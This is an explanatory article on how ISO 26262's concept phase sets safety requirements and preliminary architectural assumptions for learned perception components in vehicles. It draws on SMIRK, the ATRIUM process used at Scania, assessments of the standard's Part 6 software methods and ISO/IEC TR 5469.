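# ISO 26262 preliminary architectural assumptions and safety requirements for learned perception components

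## How ISO 26262 sets safety requirements, and what learned perception does

ISO 26262 is the international functional safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of series-production cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. ISO published the first edition in 2011 and the second, in twelve parts, in December 2018. Compliance is voluntary, but carmakers expect it of their suppliers.

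Part 3 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (second edition, 2018), covers the concept phase, in which engineers work out how a vehicle function could hurt someone, decide how rigorously it must be developed, and assign safety requirements to the parts of a design that exists only in outline. In driver assistance, some of those parts are now learned perception components, which are trained models that turn sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as a list of objects. Nobody writes the rules that such a model uses to tell a pedestrian from a traffic cone, and its developers can estimate how often it errs only after they have trained it.

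### Defining the function and finding its hazards

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*) built SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian, and published both its code and its safety argument. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, on country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian. The team deliberately kept the conditions this narrow so that it could finish the safety argument.

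The concept phase starts with the item definition. The item is the vehicle-level system or function to which engineers apply the standard, in this case pedestrian emergency braking as a whole. Engineers describe what it does, where its boundary lies, which other vehicle systems it interacts with and in what conditions it should work. They can leave the technology open at this stage. In *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) took nine kinds of driver assistance for city buses through the concept phase. Their description of a system could include sensors that supply data on the surroundings without specifying whether they were cameras or radars.

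The hazard analysis and risk assessment comes next. ISO 26262 prescribes no particular method for finding hazards. Becker and colleagues used two methods, one of which is based on guidewords. Analysts apply phrases such as "loss of function", "less than intended" or "when not requested" to each function and trace the effect on the vehicle. This produced 25 malfunctions from six emergency braking functions. Many of these lead to the same few hazards, including a bus braking too weakly, not braking at all, or braking hard for no reason. Borg and colleagues worked with two hazards, the missed pedestrian and "ghost braking".

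### Severity, exposure and controllability

A malfunction that is harmless on an empty road can be fatal in traffic. Analysts therefore pair each hazard with an operating situation and rate the pair, called a hazardous event, on three scales.

| Scale | What analysts estimate | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | The harm to people | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) |
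| Exposure (E) | How likely the vehicle is to be in that situation | E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) |
| Controllability (C) | Whether the driver or someone else can avert the harm | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |

The three ratings together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Below A lies QM, quality management, where ordinary quality processes suffice. For the worst severity class, S3, the levels in the standard, which Becker and colleagues reproduce, are these:

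| S3 | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

Suppose the car brakes at full force for no reason while another vehicle follows close behind. People could die, so severity is S3. Cars have traffic behind them on most trips, so exposure is E4. Borg and colleagues judged that the driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking, so controllability is C3. These ratings give ASIL D. If the same malfunction happens on an icy road, and the analysts rate that situation as uncommon (E2), severity and controllability stay the same and the level drops to ASIL B.

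When all three classes are 1 or higher, adding their numbers reproduces the full table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A team could therefore lower almost any rating by describing the situation so narrowly that it hardly ever occurs. Becker and colleagues point out that operating situations have to stay broad enough to prevent this.

ASIL ratings involve a good deal of judgement. In *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, Sini and Violante (2020) simulated twelve standard tests in which a car's emergency braking silently failed behind another car. Seven tests came out at ASIL B, one at A and three at QM. One reached D because the car in front braked hard when the gap was 12 metres, which left a second before the crash. Sini and Violante still settled on B, arguing that a driver who follows that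 closely is misusing the system. They also left unintended braking out of the analysis. Another team might have kept the D, and they cite earlier work in which different groups of engineers classified the same safety goal differently.

The ASIL depends heavily on the driver. Borg and colleagues rated the missed pedestrian as highly controllable because a driver can still brake. Becker and colleagues found nothing above ASIL C for their buses. They rated exposure to pedestrians higher than for cars, but judged hazards more controllable because the driver is trained. They warn that this may not hold at higher levels of automation, where there may be no such driver. For a hazard with severity S3 and exposure E4, changing controllability from C1 to C3 raises the rating from ASIL B to ASIL D.

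### From safety goal to allocated requirement

For each hazard that receives an ASIL, engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the item that mentions no technical solution. SMIRK's top-level requirement, that the system shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, covers both of its hazards. A safety goal takes the most stringent ASIL among the hazards it addresses. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the requirements derived from the goal inherit that level.

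In the last step of the concept phase, the functional safety concept, engineers decide how the item should detect and handle faults, which state counts as safe, and when to warn the driver. They turn these decisions into functional safety requirements and allocate each one to an element, meaning a part of the item that can implement it. Since the design does not exist yet, they rely on preliminary architectural assumptions about what it will be.

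SMIRK shows how much safety requirements depend on preliminary architectural assumptions, though its developers drew on newer methods as well as ISO 26262. In its architecture, a radar tracks objects ahead and software calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a trained pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules screens out physically absurd detections. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. Borg and colleagues used this architecture to split the top requirement in two. The pedestrian recognition component shall identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to collision, and it shall reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. A camera-only design would need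 a different requirement for the same safety goal, because it would have no radar to trigger the four-second condition.

The level of rigour also depends on how the vehicle uses perception. In the bus study, Becker and colleagues linked only one hazard to object detection itself, a poor warning to the driver, and rated it QM. They rated emergency braking, which also depends on detecting objects, as high as ASIL C.

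### The later steps

After the concept phase, development follows the V-model, in which engineers refine the requirements from system level down to software, then test against them in the reverse order. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) outlines the whole process for a learned lane detector in a car that keeps its lane on the motorway. The safety goal is to prevent lane departure, and one functional safety requirement, allocated to perception, is to recognise unfamiliar road scenes while driving.

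- **Technical requirements.** The camera's control unit shall receive 30 frames per second. Two different algorithms with separate cameras shall detect the lane, and a vote shall decide between them.
- **Software.** The requirements cover the training data as well as the model. Two people shall annotate every image independently, and a third shall annotate a random tenth of them again.
- **Integration.** Testers feed faults into the main processing channel and check whether the voting mechanism catches them.
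- **Safety validation.** The team drives the finished vehicle on the road. In the example it discovers that the system fails to recognise rain, and so lets the driver switch it on in weather for which nobody designed it.

Radlak and colleagues set several numbers in this illustrative example arbitrarily. The failure in the last step is still instructive because it happens without anything in the car breaking.

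### What the standard covers

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), applied this exclusion even to systems with their own performance standards, such as brakes and adaptive cruise control. The standard therefore clearly covers a short circuit that blanks the camera image, but it fits much less well when a detector works as built and still misses a pedestrian in a dark coat.

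According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the need for an approach to complement ISO 26262 became clear while ISO was revising that standard between 2016 and 2018. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance in a system without faults, and describes them as particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI systems in road vehicles.

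### What an object detector does

An object detector takes in an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, which uses images labeled with the correct answers. For SMIRK, the simulator supplied the labels, which gave each pedestrian's class and the position, width and height of the surrounding box. Borg and colleagues used YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf neural network with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs images through the network, computes how far the output is from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The team made ten passes through the training data.

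It then set the threshold, the score above which a box counts as a pedestrian, at 0.448, which kept false detections on the validation images within its limit of one per thousand images. A lower threshold would detect more real pedestrians but also produce more false detections, so reducing one of the two hazards increases the other.

Four measures recur in descriptions of how good a detector is:

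- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the area that the predicted and the labelled box share, divided by the area that they cover together. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, score 0.5.
- **Recall** is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds: true positives divided by true positives plus misses.
- **Precision** is the share of detections that are right: true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.
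- **Mean average precision** is the area under the curve of precision against recall, traced by varying the score threshold and averaged over the classes.

A detection counts as correct when its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, which Borg and colleagues set at 0.5. If a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians and outputs 5 false boxes, its recall is 90% and its precision is about 95%. True negatives have no useful meaning here because any image contains countless places with no pedestrian and no box, so the team counted false positives per image instead of calculating a false positive rate.

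None of these measures refers to a vehicle. Borg and colleagues show two predictions that count as false positives because they overlap the pedestrian with an IoU of only 0.3 and 0.4, but braking would still have been the right response if the pedestrian had been on a collision course. An average can also make a detector look safer than it is. Dangerous cases are often rare in the data, as Salay and colleagues note, so a detector can miss many of them and still score highly.

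The SMIRK team required, among other things, 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres. They took the figure from an example in AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, and then checked by experiment that it suited their system. Engineers in the concept phase can't run such a check, because they have to set requirements for a detector before there is a trained model.

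## What a preliminary architectural assumption is

A preliminary architectural assumption is a statement about the item's architecture that engineers treat as true during the concept phase so that they can derive safety requirements and allocate them to elements. The radar in SMIRK is one example, and the wording of the pedestrian detector's requirement depends on it.

Neither edition of ISO 26262 formally defines "preliminary architectural assumption", so readers must infer its meaning from how the standard uses the term. The closest study of it comes largely from Naveen Mohan of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, who worked with the truck maker Scania.

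### The wording of 2011 and 2018

Part 3, clause 8 of the first edition of ISO 26262 required engineers to derive functional safety requirements from the safety goals and safe states, "taking into account the preliminary architectural assumptions". *ATRIUM* (Mohan, Roos and colleagues, 2017) quotes this requirement and points out that the standard does not define the term. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) observes that the standard also used "preliminary architecture" and "preliminary architectural assumptions" interchangeably.

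*AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019) reports that the assumptions were to come from an external source and that the standard left their exact nature open. In practice, the vehicle's architects supply the assumptions and the safety engineers base the safety requirements on them, so the safety engineers often don't know how settled the architecture is.

In the second edition, the functional safety concept moved to clause 7 of Part 3, and the required input became a "system architectural design". Clause 7.2 still mentions preliminary architectural assumptions as a way to handle architectural information that is still immature. The foreword does not list this change among the main changes since 2011.

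The 2018 change from assumptions to a design is smaller than it looks, because the concept phase still comes before detailed development and any design available then will contain guesses. Under the 2011 text every team worked from assumptions, but since 2018 a team uses them only where its design is not ready. ISO marked Part 3 for revision in July 2024, so the wording may change again.

The next stage is development at the system level, covered by ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 4* (2018), whose clause 6.4.3 deals with the architecture. The team then has both the architecture it assumed and the one it intends to build, and its functional safety requirements hold only as far as the two agree. When an assumption has to change, ISO 26262's general change management process applies. Mohan describes this process as a change request, an analysis, a documented decision with its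 rationale, and a record of the changes made.

Some vagueness is probably unavoidable in a standard. Khabbaz Saberi (2020), in *Functional Safety*, attributes slight inconsistencies in ISO 26262 to its committee members' different viewpoints, choices of language and industry agendas, and adds that no wording can make all experts read a standard the same way.

### How much an assumption should contain

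Mohan searched Google Scholar for the exact phrase "preliminary architectural assumptions" and found only about 40 papers. The papers differed on what the assumptions consist of. Some described functions, others included hardware or used pieces of software as building blocks, and one took installation space into account. None of the papers Mohan studied explained how its authors had arrived at their assumptions.

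ISO 26262 gives no guidance on the level of detail either. Mohan, Törngren and Behere (2017), in *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving*, note that the word "functional" does not help, since a function can be described at many levels. When they designed a safety concept for a highly automated truck, they treated each electronic control unit, together with its sensors, actuators and software, as one element. The only failure they considered was an element's function becoming unavailable. This level of detail was practical because engineers usually know and document how whole units fail, and can trace those failures up to the vehicle.

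A drawback of treating each unit as a single element is that the assumptions contain nothing about what happens inside it. An architecture with an element called "forward camera system" can include the assumption that the camera covers the road ahead, but it can't include one about the trained detector that runs inside the camera unless the architects divide the element further.

Mohan proposed a definition to fill the gap. It separates the preliminary architecture, the set of functional elements that make up the item, from the preliminary architectural assumptions, which are a "view" of that architecture. The term comes from ISO 42010, a standard for describing architectures, where it means a description that addresses particular concerns. Here the concern is functional safety. The view should let an engineer look up which assumptions affect a given element, who made a particular decision,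 and which alternatives the architects rejected and why.

This is broader than a single statement taken as true, since it covers the whole record of reasoning around the architecture. It suits an organization that has to maintain that record for years. The narrower sense is better for checking whether an assumption about a perception component was right, because only an individual statement can be true or false.

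### Assumptions in the hazard analysis

The hazard analysis and risk assessment also rests on assumptions, and ISO 26262 has stricter rules for these. Clause 6.4.4.4 of Part 3 (2018 edition) requires engineers to validate them on the integrated item, meaning the complete function in the vehicle.

The SMIRK team's judgement that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses is an assumption of this sort. If it is wrong, the controllability class is wrong, and the ASIL of the safety goal may be wrong too. An error about the radar would not change the hazard's severity or controllability, or the safety goal's ASIL, but the team would have to rewrite the requirements below that goal.

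A single fact can matter to both the hazard analysis and the architecture. Mohan gives the example of how other road users react when an automated truck switches on its hazard lights. Their reaction affects how controllable a hazardous event is and whether switching on the lights is a useful safety measure.

### Safety elements out of context

A supplier that wants to sell the same camera module to several carmakers cannot wait for each to finish a hazard analysis. It can instead develop the module as a safety element out of context, meaning an element that is not developed for a particular vehicle. The supplier works from assumed requirements, which the integrator must later confirm. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) gives the standard's guidelines on this practice.

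The supplier might assume that carmakers will want pedestrian detection at ASIL B, that the module will sit behind the windscreen, and that another unit will monitor its power supply. When a carmaker buys the module, it compares these assumptions with its own safety requirements. If it requires ASIL D, either the supplier has to do more work on the module, or the carmaker has to change the vehicle's architecture so that less depends on it.

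Both kinds of assumption concern the boundary between a part and a vehicle, but from opposite sides. The carmaker makes preliminary architectural assumptions about parts that it does not have yet, and the supplier makes assumptions about vehicles that it has not seen. These can contradict each other without anyone noticing. The carmaker may assume that the camera module recognises when its own lens is dirty, while the supplier assumes that the vehicle takes care of this. (Formal contracts, in which each component's assumptions and guarantees stand side by side, are one way of catching such a mismatch.)

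Learned perception is hard to fit into this scheme. A supplier can state the temperature range it built a camera for, and a carmaker can check that range against the vehicle. For a trained detector, the supplier would also need to state which roads, weather and pedestrians the training data prepared it for, and those are much harder to write as a requirement.

### Design decisions

A design decision is something architects choose, such as where to mount a camera, while an assumption is something they believe. The two are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. Architects can make sure that a decision is carried out, but they have to check whether an assumption is true.

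Mohan illustrates this with a hypothetical side camera on a truck. The architects decide on its position, and their safety argument requires the camera and a radar to cover the same area so that one can stand in for the other. Later tests show that in some markets road spray blinds the camera 40% of the time. The decision about the camera's position has been followed, but the assumption that two sensors cover the area is false for much of the driving time in those markets.

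Repairing this is difficult. If the team moves the camera, the object classification software receives images from a different angle, and a longer cable may cause more transient errors. If it adds a wiper, the truck needs new control logic, more power and probably another control unit with its own safety requirements. Mohan concludes that architects should record assumptions together with the decisions that depend on them, because otherwise nobody can tell what else to reconsider when an assumption fails.

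### Assumptions that come with reused parts

ISO 26262 works from safety goals down to parts. Carmakers mostly work in the other direction, because they already have a platform of parts that took years to develop and want to reuse as many of them as possible. Mohan and Törngren describe a team that is designing a highly automated vehicle and considers using the existing emergency braking system's forward camera. This saves money, but earlier engineers chose the camera's field of view for a different purpose, so the team has to select other sensors to cover what the camera can't see.

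Some inherited assumptions, especially those about the driver, are less visible than a field of view, which appears in a data sheet. Mohan, Törngren and Behere examined the service brakes of a Scania truck, which had more than 700 diagnostic checks. One check detected a braking failure from the driver pressing the pedal harder and harder, as people do when a vehicle does not slow down as expected. In a vehicle that drives itself, nobody presses the pedal, so this check would never detect a failure.

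The researchers went through the checks with a list of ten questions about the driver's role. They set aside the checks that concerned the foot pedal, the trailer or faults elsewhere in the vehicle, and merged those repeated for each wheel, leaving 60. About 20 of these could run when the truck starts. The remaining 40 or so detected failures that the brake system could not handle by itself, and each led to requirements for the automated driving software.

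The researchers also left out checks that only switch on a yellow warning lamp, assuming that such failures are not dangerous during the same trip. They had no brake specialist, so they did the work with the architects responsible for the brakes. The count of 40 is therefore only a rough estimate, but it shows how much a single entry in an architecture ("service brakes: reused") can leave unstated.

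### ATRIUM, a process for keeping track

ISO 26262 made the safety concept depend on preliminary architectural assumptions but offered no method for creating them or following them up. ARP4754A, the guidelines for developing civil aircraft and their systems, is clearer and requires developers to track their assumptions. According to Mohan, it also treats the link between design decisions and safety-critical functions as crucial.

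ATRIUM, short for "ArchiTectural RefInement using Uncertainty Management", is a process that Mohan, Roos and colleagues built for this purpose at Scania. It has an "uncertain" domain for information that new knowledge could still change, and a "perceived certain" domain for what the architects know and what they have agreed to assume. Architects work mainly in the perceived certain domain, which gives them a stable basis for design, while specialists and safety engineers work on the open questions.

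An assumption is a best guess that lets design continue while a question is open. Suppose an architect needs to know how quickly a sensor restarts after a power failure. The architect records the question as a clarification and the best guess as an assumption, then designs as if the guess were true. A specialist then looks at the clarification. If the specialist cannot answer it straight away, it becomes a task with resources, a person responsible and an agreed date.

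The architects pair each element with each way it can fail. For each pair, they define a design goal, which is what the vehicle should do if that failure occurs. If the existing elements can achieve the goal, the architects do nothing more for that pair. Otherwise, they note one or more design alternatives, which are possible changes to the architecture. They choose among these only at the end, because one change may solve several problems.

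Each assumption has a status, valid or invalid, and a link to every pair whose analysis relied on it. When a specialist's answer contradicts an assumption, the architects mark the assumption invalid and add a corrected one. All the linked pairs then go back to "unprocessed", and the architects have to analyse them again. They never delete an assumption or a clarification, so anyone can later trace why the architecture looks as it does.

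A round of the process ends when the architects have dealt with all clarifications and pairs and have chosen among the alternatives. Tasks still open at that point go on a risk list. The resulting architecture comes with a list of assumptions under which it is valid and the list of risks to which it is subject.

### A camera lost during a handover

*ATRIUM* gives the example of a forward camera that is lost during the ten seconds the vehicle takes to hand control back to the driver. In the process's terms, the pair is "forward camera, lost", and the design goal is to keep the vehicle safe until the driver has taken over.

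At 80 km/h a truck covers 22 metres per second, or about 220 metres during the handover. If its radar can still measure the distance to the vehicle in front but only the camera detects the lane markings, the existing elements cannot meet the design goal and the architects need alternatives.

One alternative might be a second camera. Another might be dead reckoning, in which software estimates the truck's position in the lane from its last known position, its wheel speeds and its rate of turn. Dead reckoning needs no new hardware, but its error grows with time, say by 4 cm per second. A truck 2.55 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 47.5 cm to spare on each side. After ten seconds the error is 40 cm, so the truck is still in its lane with 7.5 cm to spare. The architects choose dead reckoning because it is cheaper.

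The architects have assumed that the driver takes over within ten seconds. Suppose a specialist in driver behaviour, assigned to check this, finds that some drivers need 15 seconds. The architects mark the assumption invalid, and the pair "forward camera, lost" becomes unprocessed again. After 15 seconds of dead reckoning the error is 60 cm, so the truck may have crossed the line. Dead reckoning is therefore no longer acceptable, but the second camera still is.

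Although the new handover time was a fact about people, it changed which sensors the truck needs and which requirements they have to meet. Without the recorded link between the handover time and the choice of dead reckoning, an engineer who received the new figure might have had no reason to look at the camera.

### What happened when Scania used it

The case study in *ATRIUM* concerned a Level 3 driving function, where the vehicle drives itself under limited conditions and a person must be ready to take over on request. The aim was to make an existing system robust against single failures. The architects considered about 25 elements and three failure modes, although three modes cannot cover every way perception can go wrong.

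| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs of element and failure mode | about 80 |
| Pairs that needed design alternatives | 9 |
| Clarifications that the architects requested | about 40 |
| Clarifications that specialists resolved | 25 |
| Clarifications that became tasks | about 10 |
| Share of clarifications and tasks that invalidated an assumption | about 30% |

The existing truck could already handle roughly 70 of the 80 pairs, which supports building on a platform that engineers know well. About three in ten of the guesses that the architects checked with a specialist were wrong (the last figure in the table), even though most of the questions concerned their own company's trucks and someone in the organization often knew the answer. This second figure is more important for judging preliminary architectural assumptions in general.

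This figure covers the assumptions the architects asked about, not all the ones they made. They asked about points they were unsure of, which were presumably wrong more often than the rest. But the figure also leaves out assumptions that nobody thought to question or even write down. Mohan reports that the process revealed several unstated assumptions about the elements, but there is no way of knowing how many remained.

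The evidence for the process is thin. The paper covers one function, and its evaluation is qualitative. Reviewers judged the results better than those of Scania's previous methods and those of a control group of architects who worked on the same function. Nobody measured whether the resulting truck was safer. Two of the five authors were Mohan's main collaborators at Scania, and Mohan acknowledges that relying so heavily on one company's engineers could have introduced bias. The paper also omits the details of the case because they are confidential, which makes the study hard to repeat.

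Scania applied ATRIUM in further projects. By 2018 it had integrated a prototype of a supporting tool into its own software and regarded the method as a standard way of working. This is reasonable evidence that architects find the process usable and worth the extra effort.

### An assumption about a trained detector

ATRIUM works best when somebody can answer the architects' questions, but early in development there is often nobody who can do this for perception. Mohan and Törngren point out that developers typically rate a perception algorithm on a particular data set, whereas its exact performance depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. At the start of a project, the team does not know all the situations in this domain, so early estimates are inaccurate, and even specialists may be unable to give better ones.

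Suppose an architect using ATRIUM assumes that a detector will find pedestrians reliably at up to 80 metres. The perception specialist cannot confirm this before training, so clarifying it becomes a task. If the architects finish their round before the detector exists, ATRIUM allows them to put the open task on the risk list and proceed with the rest of the design. But an architecture for automated driving may depend more on this assumption than on any other, and the risk list only records that it is still unconfirmed.

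An assumption can only be marked valid or invalid. This is also harder to do for a detector's performance than for whether a truck has a second camera, because a detector finds only some share of pedestrians, and that share differs between noon and dusk. To give such an assumption a status, the architects have to include a number and the conditions in which it should hold, as the SMIRK team did in its accuracy requirement.

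Mohan and Törngren proposed replacing some of the guesswork with simulation. The team would describe the operational design domain as a set of scenarios and test every version of the concept against the same set, using progressively more accurate models of the parts. If the vehicle dynamics group revised its estimate of the braking distance, for example, the architects could quickly see whether the sensors still covered a large enough area. The method depends on how complete the scenarios are, and Mohan and Törngren expected teams to keep revising them as tests, accident data and failures in the field revealed unforeseen cases.

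## What it means that a network's internals cannot be inspected

Engineers often call a trained pedestrian detector a black box because they cannot check an architect's assumptions about it by reading the code, as they can with ordinary software once it is written. The term covers three different situations, and ISO 26262 already addresses one of them.

### Three kinds of black box

In the first situation, a carmaker that buys a camera module may never see the supplier's source code, but the supplier's own engineers can read it. Part 8 of ISO 26262 deals with this through a development interface agreement, in which the carmaker and supplier settle who performs which safety activities and which documents they exchange. The supplier reviews its code, and the carmaker can rely on the evidence without reading the code itself, as long as the reviewers are competent. The same applies to a safety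 element out of context.

In the second situation, anyone can open the model, but nobody can turn its contents into a rule. If a programmer had mistakenly set the four-second limit for calling the detector to 0.4 seconds in SMIRK's published code, a reviewer could spot the error. But reading the detector's 7.5 million parameters at one per second would take 87 days without a break, and the reader still could not say what makes the detector report a pedestrian.

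In the third situation, engineers have no complete specification to compare the model with. They can require it to identify pedestrians, but they can't specify which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian, because people recognise pedestrians partly from examples rather than from a definition. Developers have labels instead, but these give the right answer only for the labelled images.

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on functional safety and AI, draws similar distinctions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it word for word as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report defines transparency as making appropriate information about a system's internal processes available to the people concerned, and explainability as expressing the important factors behind a result in a way that people can understand. It lists the lack of a specification written in advance separately, among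 the problems of verification.

The second and third situations can occur independently. If a neural network is trained to calculate braking distance, nobody can read a rule off its parameters, but physics supplies a specification. For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and decelerating at 8 m/s² should stop in 25 metres. Anyone can follow the questions in a small decision tree that classifies shapes as pedestrians, but no specification establishes whether they are the right questions. A neural pedestrian detector has neither readable rules nor a specification to check them against.

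### Which activities rely on readable code

Under Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development, developers apply a list of methods, and more of them at higher ASILs, on the principle that careful work leaves few enough faults. They do not have to measure how often a program errs and bring the rate below a limit. Several of the methods depend on people or tools understanding the code.

| Activity | With ordinary code | With a trained neural network |
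|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | The programmer leads colleagues through the code step by step | Colleagues can follow the arithmetic but not the reasons for a result |
| Inspection | Reviewers examine the code against set criteria | Reviewers have the same difficulty, and few criteria to apply |
| Control-flow analysis | Analysts check the order in which statements can run, and look for code that never runs | There are typically no branches to analyse |
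| Data-flow analysis | Analysts follow each value from where the program sets it to where it uses it | Analysts can follow values from layer to layer, but this reveals the design and not what the network learned |
| Tracing | Engineers link each requirement to the software unit that fulfils it | Engineers can link a requirement to the whole network but not to a part of it |

The last row matters most for a safety argument. In ordinary software, engineers usually give each hazard its own countermeasure and can check each one separately. In a network, the countermeasures share the same parameters. If a team adds night-time images because the detector misses pedestrians after dark, the retrained detector may also behave differently at noon. TR 5469 points out that developers cannot be certain what effect such data had, or test that effect separately for each risk.

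Much of the software around the network is still readable. The libraries that multiply matrices, the code that scales the camera image and the program that runs the model on the chip are conventional software. Reviewers can inspect them for a wrong image size or a memory error, and ISO 26262 applies to them much as it does to a brake controller.

### Checking Part 6 method by method

Two assessments from the University of Waterloo determined how much of Part 6 still applies when a component is learned. Their counts are for the 2011 edition, which has since been replaced.

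Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the software architecture. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units, and sorted the 34 techniques into those that work unchanged, those that need adapting and those that make no sense for a learned component. About 40% fell into the last group. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a trained model. Fault injection works unchanged, since testers can break connections in a network or alter its weights at random. Walk-throughs need adapting because the network is opaque.

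Losing a rule about variable names matters little, because the rule is only a means of helping people understand code. Salay and colleagues therefore proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique and accept any mature technique that serves it. This works well where such a technique exists, but for understanding what a large network has learned, they could cite only research in progress.

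In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) started from the 27 unit-level methods that ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D and focused on the seven that the Waterloo team judged to need adapting. They asked two functional safety experts how to handle each, first in writing and then in interviews of 48 and 30 minutes. For inspection, the recommendation was to examine the training tools and the network's design instead of the trained network. The experts thought existing tools could handle static code analysis and two measures of code coverage.

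Code coverage measures reveal little about a network because it has hardly any branches, so one test image runs almost all of its code. Henriksson and colleagues therefore considered branch coverage irrelevant and wanted to know how strongly the output reacts to small disturbances of the input. Their advice to inspect the training process is sensible, because a reviewer can find mislabelled images or a faulty training script. But a flawless process can still produce a detector that misses people in wheelchairs, and two interviews are little evidence for changing a standard.

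The second Waterloo assessment separated the effects of the two kinds of opacity. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed 83 methods. For each verification and testing method, they asked whether it would still work without a specification, and whether it would still work if nobody could interpret the implementation. (Verification here means checking a design or its code, and testing means running it.) They gave a method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it at a given ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. The score was the share of the total weight that remained usable. For example, two highly recommended methods and one recommended method have a total weight of 5, so if only one of the highly recommended methods still works, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. They averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

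| Condition | Verification still usable | Testing still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification exists, but people can't interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

When a network's internals cannot be inspected, three quarters of the standard's verification no longer applies, but almost all of its testing still does. A missing specification rules out about half of each. These figures depend on two researchers' judgement of each method, and they measure how much of the standard still applies, not how safe the component is.

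The table doesn't cover a pedestrian detector, which has neither a specification nor readable internals, but its figures can be used to estimate limits for one. A method that fails when one of the two is missing also fails when both are, so at most 26% of verification and 52% of testing can remain. The missing specification removes 48% of testing and the unreadable internals remove 3%, so at least 49% of testing remains, assuming that no method works with either one alone but fails without both. For verification, the two losses add up to more than 100%, so possibly nothing remains.

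A breakthrough in inspecting networks' internals would make much of verification workable, but it would hardly help testing, because testing requires a specification of the correct output.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed replacing the missing specification with two documents. One would contain everything engineers can state exactly about the component's behaviour, such as that moving a pedestrian sideways in the image must not change the classification. The other would specify the data for training and testing. They also proposed a decision gate that would require developers to show that ordinary programming cannot meet a requirement before they use machine learning. In their view, "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" would fail this test because suitable sensors and signal processing can do it. Developers could therefore train only those components that lack a complete specification.

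Their proposal shows that the second kind of opacity is less absolute than the term "black box" implies. The parameters are available, and a computer can process them even if a person can't make sense of them. Researchers have built programs that prove properties of a neural network for every input in a defined range, for instance that slightly brightening an image never makes a detection disappear. The property must be stated mathematically, which is possible for a change in brightness but not for "finds every pedestrian", so the missing specification also limits what formal proof can establish. Size is another obstacle, and TR 5469 describes formal verification as possible to some degree but hardly for a whole AI system.

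### The classes of ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the successor

TR 5469 sorts AI technology by how far existing functional safety standards can cope with it.

- Class I technology can go through development and review under existing standards. A simple linear formula whose parameters engineers set by hand is one example.
- With Class II technology, existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
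- For Class III technology, no known set of methods is enough.

A second scale, the usage level, describes what the technology does in the system. Level A1 means the technology works inside a safety-related system and can make automated decisions there. At level D, it has no influence on the safety function because engineers have separated the two. The levels in between cover uses such as diagnostics and development tools.

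One component can contain technology of several classes. The libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. TR 5469 would allow engineers to treat the model as Class I if people could fully explain its behaviour, but it describes this as generally the harder route. The alternative is to judge the model indirectly, from how its developers built it and how it performs in tests.

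The report's example is a car whose cameras feed a deep neural network. It places the network at usage level A1 and in Class II, on the grounds that methods are available for each property that matters, including interpretability and "specifiability". Under specifiability, it addresses how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. Its answers concern the amount and variety of the data and the quality of the labels, and include the same annotation rule that Radlak and colleagues used for their lane detector. These are good precautions, but they specify the data set rather than what a pedestrian looks like. A safety argument would still have to show that they reduce the risk far enough, so the label "Class II" can't serve as evidence that they do.

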